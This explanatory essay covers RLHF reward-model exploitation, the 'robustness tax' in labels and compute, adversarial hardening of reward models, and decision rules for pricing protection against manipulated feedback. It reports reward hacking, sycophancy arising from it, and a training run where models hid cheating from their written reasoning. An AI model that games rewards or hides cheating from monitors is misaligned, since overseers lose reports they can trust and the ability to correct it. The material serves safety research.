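Gleave argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that this kind of exploitation threatens many plans for making AI safe. Most of these plans use one model to train or check another, and training can reward the second model for exploiting its overseer's errors. Making the overseer more capable may not protect it. KataGo, a Go program, plays better than any human, but a program trained to exploit it began winning decisively after training for only 0.3% as long as KataGo had. Hardening KataGo against the attack raised that figure to 6% but did not stop the attack.

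A critic who replied to the post agreed that policies exploit reward models, but thought that the only important effect was to increase the number of labels needed. When the policy finds an exploit, raters see it in the policy's answers. If they recognise it as bad, their judgements correct the reward model for the answers that the policy now gives. The reward model only has to be right about answers within the policy's current reach. Each batch of labels therefore allows a little more training, and a fragile reward model needs new batches more often. The critic added that larger models seemed to need fewer labels, and that commercial pressure would encourage further progress.

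The argument assumes that the policy cannot fool the raters themselves and that labels arrive faster than the policy finds new exploits. The critic treated fooling the raters as a separate problem.

Gleave came to accept much of this for ordinary RLHF. At worst, the policy would move from one exploit to the next and be useless, but probably not very dangerous. The disagreement was about how many labels would be enough. Gleave thought the number might grow exponentially if the reward model was fragile and only linearly if it generalised well. Suppose an answer can have any combination of 20 flaws. If the reward model learns from one correction that a flaw is bad wherever it occurs, 20 corrections are enough. If it learns only about the exact combinations that raters have marked down, raters may have to correct about a million combinations. At that point, the developer might as well train the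 policy directly on human scores, without a reward model.

Gleave also doubted that RLHF's past success was a good guide to its future performance. So far, the technique has mostly brought out abilities that a model already had, which takes little training. Teaching a model to do something better than any person would take many more steps, and developers might not be able to collect labels quickly enough. The critic replied that predicting human writing well might itself require more than human ability, so developers could achieve a lot by bringing out abilities a model already has. Neither argument helps when answers are too complex for raters to judge, because new labels then don't correct the reward model's errors.

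The critic thought DPO might avoid the problem because it trains without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected that the errors would remain implicitly, since DPO is derived from the same objective.

The two also disagreed about harms not measured by the number of labels. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could create a part of the policy that works against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part or train it to escape notice. The critic saw no strong reason to expect a short period of exploiting a reward model to change how the policy behaves elsewhere, and expected such failures to be harmless and to show up early. Gleave at first called these harms the central concern, but later gave them less weight, arguing that a fragile overseer would be a problem even if the policy restarted from scratch after every correction.

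### The robustness tax

Neither side had figures for the extra feedback, but Gleave suggested an experiment that could supply them:

1. Save a copy of the policy, then train it on the current reward model.
2. Ask raters to judge the new policy's answers, and retrain the reward model on their judgements.
3. If the raters found an exploit, return the policy to the saved copy and repeat the training with the corrected reward model.
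4. Once the raters approve of the result, save it and move on.

The surviving policy keeps nothing it learned from exploits that raters caught. Gleave expected this method to need many more labels than ordinary RLHF, and proposed the difference as a measure of the "robustness tax". Suppose ordinary training takes 20 rounds with 1,000 labels each. If each round takes three attempts on average under this method, the total rises from 20,000 labels to 60,000, and relative efficiency is 33%. Later rounds might need fewer attempts, though, because the labels from failed attempts stay in the data.

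The original post used the same term for a loss of ordinary accuracy. In 2022, one of the best robust image classifiers labelled 84% of unaltered photographs correctly, a level that ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier. A developer may face both taxes, needing more labels and still getting a worse result.

Nobody appears to have published a run of the full rollback procedure. The nearest experiment is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which simulates repeated rounds of training and fresh feedback, using a separate reward model in place of the raters. Overoptimisation, where predicted reward rises while true quality falls, became less severe with each round, which supports the critic. But the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimisation never disappeared. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most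 robust choice, though it left the policy less room to improve.

Restarting every round resembles a rollback, but these conclusions are about quality after a given round, whereas the robustness tax is the number of extra labels needed to reach the same quality. The plateau could also be an error floor, in which case no single multiple would describe the tax. Three rounds are too few to tell a floor from very slow progress.

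### How much data robust classification needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that resistance to exploitation can require much more data even in a very simple problem. Each item has *d* features and belongs to one of two classes. Each feature is shifted slightly in an unknown direction in one class and in the opposite direction in the other. An ordinary classifier has to identify an item's class, and a robust one has to do so even after an adversary has changed every feature by up to ε.

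For example, suppose that a learner sorts answers into good and bad using 10,000 features. Each feature is shifted by 1 unit, in a direction that depends on whether the answer is good or bad, and has random noise with a standard deviation of 6 units. One feature alone gives little information, but a learner that combines them all can see a single labelled answer, use that answer's features as weights, and misclassify only about 0.3% of new answers. Now suppose that an adversary can change each feature by 0.25 units, which is far less than the noise. The learner's weights are mostly noise, and the adversary can push each feature in whichever direction does the most harm given its weight. These small changes add up, so the learner misclassifies about 72% of the altered answers.

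Averaging more labelled answers removes noise from the weights, which leaves the adversary less to exploit. In this example, five labelled answers bring the error on altered answers below 1%. With a million features, and the noise scaled up so that one labelled answer is still enough for ordinary accuracy, the robust learner needs 23. With 100 million features, it needs about 170.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in general. When the noise is as large as ordinary learning from one example allows, the number of examples *n* needed for robust accuracy satisfies

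$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

for constants *c* and *c*′ and values of ε up to a quarter of a unit, provided that ε is not so small that one example is still enough. The lower bound holds even against an adversary who uses a single fixed change for each class and never looks at the classifier.

A similar pattern appeared with real photographs. A network trained to resist small changes correctly classified about 87% of unaltered test images but only 47% of altered ones. It had fitted its training images almost perfectly, including altered versions, so the failure was in generalising to new images.

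The extra data are not always necessary. If every feature is either +1 or −1, a learner can round each one to the nearer value before classifying. Small changes then have no effect, and one example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues think this helps explain why robust learning had worked well on handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white.

A shortage of labels may also limit learning less than a shortage of data. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into two parts. One is ordinary inaccuracy, which a learner needs labels to reduce. The other is instability, where the prediction changes when the adversary alters the input. A learner can measure instability without knowing the right answer. They found that with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary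 learning. In the example with 10,000 features, the learner could get a label for one answer and sort four others by their similarity to it, with an error rate of about 0.3% for each.

A chatbot developer can generate unlimited unlabelled answers for measuring a reward model's instability, but the measurement requires knowing which changes should make no difference. Tiny changes to a photograph's pixels do not alter what it shows, whereas adding the word "not" to an answer can reverse its meaning. Someone has to decide which changes to a text are harmless, which is again a judgement about values.

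Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* that, as training data accumulate, a robust classifier can fall further behind an ordinary one on unaltered data before it starts to catch up. Their proof covers simple models much like those of Schmidt and colleagues.

These theorems support Gleave's claim that fragility can change how the data requirement grows, not just multiply it by a constant. But growth with the square root of the number of features is far slower than exponential growth. The setting also differs from RLHF in two ways, which have opposite effects on the data requirement. A policy in RLHF can output any text, so it has more freedom than an adversary limited to small changes. But raters in RLHF see the policy's actual exploits, which are more informative than the randomly drawn examples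 in the theorems.

### Training against an artificial attacker

A developer can also search for exploits before the policy finds them. The method of Bukharin and colleagues trains a separate attacking policy against one reward model, *R*₁, using another, *R*₂, as a check. For each answer it writes, the attacker earns

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 \text{ is above its average for the prompt} \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

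where λ is about 10 and the constant *C* is large enough to make the second case always worse. The attacker therefore looks for answers that the target rates above average and the other model rates very low. The developer keeps the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, pairs each one with an ordinary answer, and records the ordinary answer as the better of the two. About 1,000 such pairs go into the training data, and the developer trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

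This needs no new human labels, because it treats disagreement between the models as a sign of low quality. That sign is reliable only for strange answers. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 among the attacker's answers but −0.05 among ordinary ones. A simpler defence that penalises disagreement on every answer would therefore mostly add noise.

The automatic labels are sometimes wrong. Bukharin and colleagues asked four people to judge the attacks on the three leading reward models, and the judges agreed that the attacker's answer was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacker's answers were too similar.

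With the hardened reward model, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one. In the simulated version of the experiment, however, its best result was only slightly better. The method mainly helps a developer who can't tell when to stop training, and it helps less if the developer collects fresh judgements often enough to notice when the policy stops improving. There was little sign that hardening made the reward model worse at ordinary comparisons. On a standard test of reward models, the overall score rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, although the score for simple chat fell from 97.2% to 96.1%.

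The main added requirement was computation, which tripled from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. The increase was about 13 GPU-minutes per added pair. Some of the extra resources needed for robustness can therefore be computing time rather than expert labels, which is useful if those labels are scarce.

If 2,000 automatic labels are enough to defeat an attack, the exponential growth that Gleave feared did not occur here. But the experiment shows only that this particular attacker stopped finding exploits. That attacker can't find errors that both reward models share, and policies trained in the ordinary way still eventually began to exploit the hardened model.

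Other results suggest that a more robust reward model lets the developer rely less on the drift penalty. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained with hardened reward models tended to stay closer to the starting model at the same penalty strength. An AI judge preferred one of these policies to its starting model in 57.7% of comparisons and the starting model in 37.3%. Stronger hardening reduced drift further but produced no significant difference in the judge's preferences. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model cautious enough that the policy can maximise its score without a drift penalty. In the earlier example, removing the overrated answers would let a developer use a β of 0.5 and get twice the improvement available at a β of 1.

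### Harms that label counts miss

Exploiting errors in a reward model uses up labels, and it can also lead to other bad behavior, so its effects may continue after the developer corrects the reward model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to game a reward model on programming tasks. The policy also became more sycophantic, although nothing in the training rewarded sycophancy. Raters who checked only the policy's code would not have seen this change, so their labels would not have corrected it.

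Beigi and colleagues trained an auditor to recognise exploitation from the reward model's internal activity, and reduced the reward for suspicious answers. An auditor trained on one kind of task also helped to suppress exploits on others. Generalisation of this kind would keep the number of corrections closer to 20 than to a million. But the researchers deliberately trained the first policy to exploit the reward model, so the experiment does not show whether a brief accidental reward has the same effect, or how hard the effect is to remove.

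A small training run at Google provides evidence that training can hide a problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that, in the run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

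If the amount of cheating rose by the same 26%, there were 126 cases at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned cases would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This gives some support to Gleave's worry that correction can teach a policy to escape notice. But the penalty applied to the model's reasoning, and raters who judge only the final answers do not put the same direct pressure on it. The drop is a clearer problem for the critic's assumption that exploits will show up in the feedback, because a developer who looks for exploits in the written reasoning would miss a growing share of them.

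## How much protection is worth buying

A robust method gives up some learning efficiency in exchange for some protection against manipulation. In the terms Anscombe borrowed from fire insurance, the lost efficiency is the premium. Whether a developer should use the method depends on the premium and the protection, and also on how likely manipulation is and how much harm it would do. When nobody knows how likely manipulation is, standard decision rules can give opposite answers.

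### Four rules and one table

Suppose a developer can train either an ordinary learner or a robust one. The table gives the total loss in thousands of dollars, counting both the price of labels and the harm from a bad policy.

| | Honest feedback | Manipulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 10 | 60 |
| Robust learner | 30 | 50 |

Robustness adds 20 to the loss when feedback is honest and saves 10 when it is manipulated. The oldest rule for choosing between the two learners is to minimise expected loss. If manipulation has probability *p*, the ordinary learner loses 10 + 50*p* on average and the robust one loses 30 + 20*p*. The robust learner is therefore better only if *p* is above two thirds.

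Abraham Wald's minimax rule, from the 1940s, needs no probabilities. It picks the learner with the smaller worst-case loss, here the robust one. Leonard Savage thought this unduly conservative, according to *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023), and proposed minimax regret in a 1951 review of Wald's book. Regret here is the extra loss from a single decision, rather than a long run of them, compared with the best choice in the same circumstances. The ordinary learner's regret is never more than 10, but the robust learner's can reach 20, so Savage's rule picks the ordinary one.

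The last rule, maxmin expected utility, uses a range of probabilities. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; final version 1989) begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People offered $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn tend to prefer the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability explains this, because black and red cannot both be less than 50% likely in the second urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by the least favourable one. Someone who is sure only that the second urn holds at least 30 balls of each colour would then value a bet on it at $30, compared with $50 for the first urn.

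They prove that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of axioms acts as if following this rule for some set of probabilities. These axioms differ from those of ordinary expected utility mainly by allowing for hedging. A person who prefers one gamble to another must still prefer it after mixing each with the same sure payoff, but may change their mind after mixing each with a third gamble, because the third gamble might offset the risks of only one of them.

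In the next table, *a* is the learner, *s* is the state of the feedback, ℓ is the loss and *C* is the set of probabilities the developer considers possible. The developer's best guess for *p* is 20%, but anything from 5% to 80% seems possible.

| Rule | Choose the learner that achieves | Ordinary | Robust | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $\min_a \sum_s P(s)\,\ell(a,s)$ | 20 | 34 | Ordinary |
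| Minimax | $\min_a \max_s \ell(a,s)$ | 60 | 50 | Robust |
| Minimax regret | $\min_a \max_s\,[\ell(a,s) - \min_b \ell(b,s)]$ | 10 | 20 | Ordinary |
| Maxmin expected utility | $\min_a \max_{P \in C} \sum_s P(s)\,\ell(a,s)$ | 50 | 46 | Robust |

Maxmin expected utility would favour the ordinary learner instead if the highest probability in the range were below two thirds. The rule is equivalent to minimising expected loss when the range is a single probability, and to minimax when it runs from 0 to 1. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, therefore treats it as a hybrid for people who can state some probabilities but not all.

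The rules also differ when the developer can divide its tasks between the two learners. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, shows that a decision-maker using minimax regret then tends to diversify, to balance the two possible mistakes. In this example, a developer following that rule would use the robust learner for a third of the tasks, which limits regret to 6.7 in either state. Under minimax, the developer would still use the robust learner for all of them.

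### Oddities of the cautious rules

The choice among these rules is still controversial, as *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) notes, and the cautious ones can behave strangely. Suppose the developer could also hire only raters with verified identities, for a loss of 35 whether or not anyone attempts manipulation. The ordinary learner's greatest regret rises to 25, because the new option does much better when feedback is manipulated. The robust learner's stays at 20, and the new option's is 25. Adding the verified raters therefore changes the minimax-regret choice from the ordinary learner to the robust one, even though the verified raters aren't chosen. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compared rival rules using axioms, which make such differences explicit.

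Under maxmin expected utility, receiving information can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a developer knows there is exactly a 50% chance that raters prefer a new style of answer. Launching it gains 3 points if they do and loses 1 if they don't, for an average gain of 1. An anonymous account then reports that raters prefer the new style. If the developer has no idea how likely the account is to tell the truth, the chance that raters prefer the style could now be anything from 0 to 100%. At the least favourable probability, the launch loses 1 point, so a developer following the maxmin rule cancels it. The developer would also cancel after the opposite report, and so would do better not to read the report.

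Statisticians call this widening of the range "dilation". In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern argue that someone who reasons with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring relevant information. A developer who adopts this rule may therefore have to discard some honest feedback just because its source is unknown.

### A cap on the worst case

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise, now called the restricted Bayes rule. The developer makes a best guess at the probabilities and minimises expected loss, but considers only methods whose worst-case loss stays below a cap:

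$$\min_{\delta}\ r(G_0,\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\theta} R(\delta,\theta) \le \text{cap}$$

Here δ is a method, *R*(δ, θ) is its expected loss when the truth is θ, and *r* is the average of *R* weighted by the guessed probabilities *G*₀. In the first table, when *p* is 20%, a cap of 55 requires the developer to use the robust learner for half the tasks, which raises expected loss from 20 to 27. Each $1,000 reduction in the cap adds $1,400 to expected loss.

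When more methods are available, the efficiency lost for each further gain in protection depends on how much protection the learner already has. In *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, Koenker and Gu (2026) simulated a case in which a learner sees one noisy report of each person's true view. True views vary around a known average as much as the noise does, so the best method on average moves every report halfway to that average. For someone whose view is four standard deviations from the average, this method's expected squared error is 4.25 times the variance of the noise, compared with 0.5 times for people in general. The minimax solution, which takes every report at face value, has an expected squared error equal to the noise variance for everyone.

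A simple compromise moves each report halfway to the average, but never by more than a fixed distance *k*. This rule comes close to the exact restricted Bayes solution. In the table, *k* is in standard deviations of the noise, and errors are multiples of the noise variance.

| Limit *k* | Average error if the guess is right | Premium | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0% | Unlimited |
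| 0.99 | 0.53 | 6% | 1.98 |
| 0.61 | 0.60 | 20% | 1.37 |
| 0.39 | 0.69 | 38% | 1.15 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

A premium of 6% limits an error that was previously unlimited. At the other end of the curve, reducing the worst case from 1.15 to 1.00 raises the premium from 38% to 100%, so most of the minimax solution's premium comes from the last small improvement.

Hodges and Lehmann's rule is also a form of maxmin expected utility. Suppose the developer trusts the guess *G*₀ except for a share ε of cases, about which it knows nothing. The least favourable possibility puts that whole share on the worst truth, so the developer should minimise

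$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r(G_0,\delta) + \varepsilon\,\max_{\theta} R(\delta,\theta)$$

Each cap corresponds to a value of ε, so a developer can choose a cap by deciding how much of its guess might be wrong. The three middle rows of the table correspond to ε values of 5%, 20% and 40%.

### The price of robustness

In 2004, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim described a similar trade-off in planning problems and called it the price of robustness. In their method, the planner chooses a number Γ and assumes that at most Γ of the uncertain quantities will take their worst values at once. Bertsimas (2011) calls this limit a budget of uncertainty, and notes that the planner can often calculate in advance how much protection a given budget provides.

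Suppose that 100 contractors are each asked for 100 labels, but each independently delivers either 90 or 110, with equal probability. To be safe even if all of them fall short, the developer needs a reserve of 1,000 labels. A reserve of 200, a fifth of that size, will be too small only 1.8% of the time, and a reserve of 300 only 0.1% of the time. Smaller reserves are usually enough because random shortfalls and surpluses mostly cancel, so the typical total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of contractors, while the worst case grows in proportion to it.

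The small reserve is enough only if the contractors fall short independently. If one person secretly controls all 100 contractors and makes them fall short together half the time, the reserve of 200 is too small half the time. A small budget protects well against accidents, but a budget against manipulation has to cover everything a single attacker can coordinate. The same problem arises when a bandit learner's corruption budget has to be guessed.

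### When extra labels pay for themselves

Suppose a developer needs 10,000 labels at $1 each, and a robust method with the median's efficiency would need 57% more. The premium is $5,700. If manipulation has probability *p* and the method would prevent harm worth *L*, the extra labels pay when

$$p > \frac{0.57 \times \text{number of labels} \times \text{price per label}}{L}$$

| Harm prevented, *L* | Break-even *p*, labels at $1 | Break-even *p*, expert labels at $30 |
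|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Never pays | Never pays |
| $10,000 | 57% | Never pays |
| $100,000 | 5.7% | Never pays |
| $1 million | 0.57% | 17% |
| $10 million | 0.057% | 1.7% |
| $1 billion | 0.00057% | 0.017% |

A developer who knows only the order of magnitude of *L* can still decide many cases this way. If labels cost $1 each, the protection isn't worth buying for a toy project, but it almost certainly is for a system with a billion dollars at stake.

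But the formula compares the robust method with no protection at all, and a cheaper method may provide most of the benefit. In the earlier example, one liar in 100 moved the mean by 9.4 points, Huber's estimator by 0.16 and the median by 0.13. Huber's estimator needs about 5% more labels than the mean, which cost $530 here. If harm is proportional to the error and the mean's error would cost $10 million, Huber's estimator pays for itself once *p* exceeds about 0.005%. Using the median instead costs another $5,170 and prevents less than half a percent more of the harm, so the extra spending is worthwhile only if *p* is above 10%.

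The median does better against a larger attack. If a tenth of the raters enter 100, the highest score the form allows, the mean moves by 4 points, Huber's estimator by about 1.8 and the median by about 1.4. With the same $10 million at stake, switching from the mean to Huber's estimator breaks even if the probability of such an attack is about 0.01%, and switching from Huber's estimator to the median breaks even at about 0.5%.

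### Attackers who respond to the defence

The calculation treats *p* as fixed, but people are less likely to attack a system that they expect to resist. Let *p*₀ and *L*₀ be the chance of an attack and its harm without the defence, and *p*₁ and *L*₁ the same quantities with it. The premium is worth paying if it is less than

$$p_0L_0 - p_1L_1$$

Suppose an attack on the ordinary learner would do $200,000 of harm and has a 5% chance of happening. The robust method prevents 90% of the harm, and most attackers give up, so the chance falls to 0.5%. Expected harm drops from $10,000 to $100, a saving of $9,900, which justifies a premium of $5,700. But an auditor who looks only at the protected system will see a 0.5% chance of preventing $180,000 of harm and value the defence at $900. Because that is less than the premium, the auditor will recommend dropping the defence, and the attackers will come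 back.

Deterrence can also make full protection unnecessary. If an attack costs $1,000 to mount and earns the attacker $10,000 against the ordinary learner but nothing against the robust one, then protecting slightly more than 90% of tasks at random makes attacks unprofitable. This works only if attackers know the odds but can't tell which tasks are protected.

None of this applies to a policy that exploits errors in its reward model. Training finds those errors without anyone deciding whether an attack is worthwhile, so a developer can't rely on a defence to deter exploitation. Some human attackers will also change methods instead of giving up, for example by opening fake accounts after a developer limits each rater's influence.

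### Threats without a track record

Few developers have the data to estimate *p*. If 100 similar training runs have passed without manipulation, *p* could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. With $1 million at stake and labels costing $1 each, the developer would need about 525 clean runs to conclude that *p* is below the break-even value of 0.57%. That conclusion also assumes that the developer would have noticed any attack and that future attacks will resemble past ones, and the second assumption is false for a new form of manipulation.

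Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can support. A precise probability for a new kind of attack would usually be an example. The developer could instead apply maxmin expected utility to the range from 0 to 3%. This rule uses the top of the range, so the developer would buy the protection whenever it would prevent more than $190,000 of harm.

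Minimax ignores *p*, so it needs no estimate of it, but it can overpay for protection against implausible threats. It would have a developer spend $5,700 to prevent a billion-dollar loss with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, although the expected harm is $1. Minimax regret would do the same, since a regret of $5,700 is much smaller than one of nearly a billion dollars. Both rules depend heavily on which threats the developer includes in the table. All four rules depend on this to some extent because, as Manski points out, decision theory assumes that the decision maker has listed every possible state of the world, and a developer can't list an attack that nobody has imagined.

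### Harm that extra labels do not prevent

*L* must be the harm the method prevents, which can be much less than the harm an attack would do. In the attack by a tenth of the raters, if the mean's error would cost $1 million, the median's error would still cost about $350,000. More labels from the same raters will not reduce that remaining harm.

The developer can reduce that harm by spending money on the raters instead, for example by checking their identities. Cutting the share of false ratings from 10% to 1% lowers the floor about tenfold, which prevents about another $320,000 of harm. If the chance of an attack is 5%, the checks are worth up to about $16,000.
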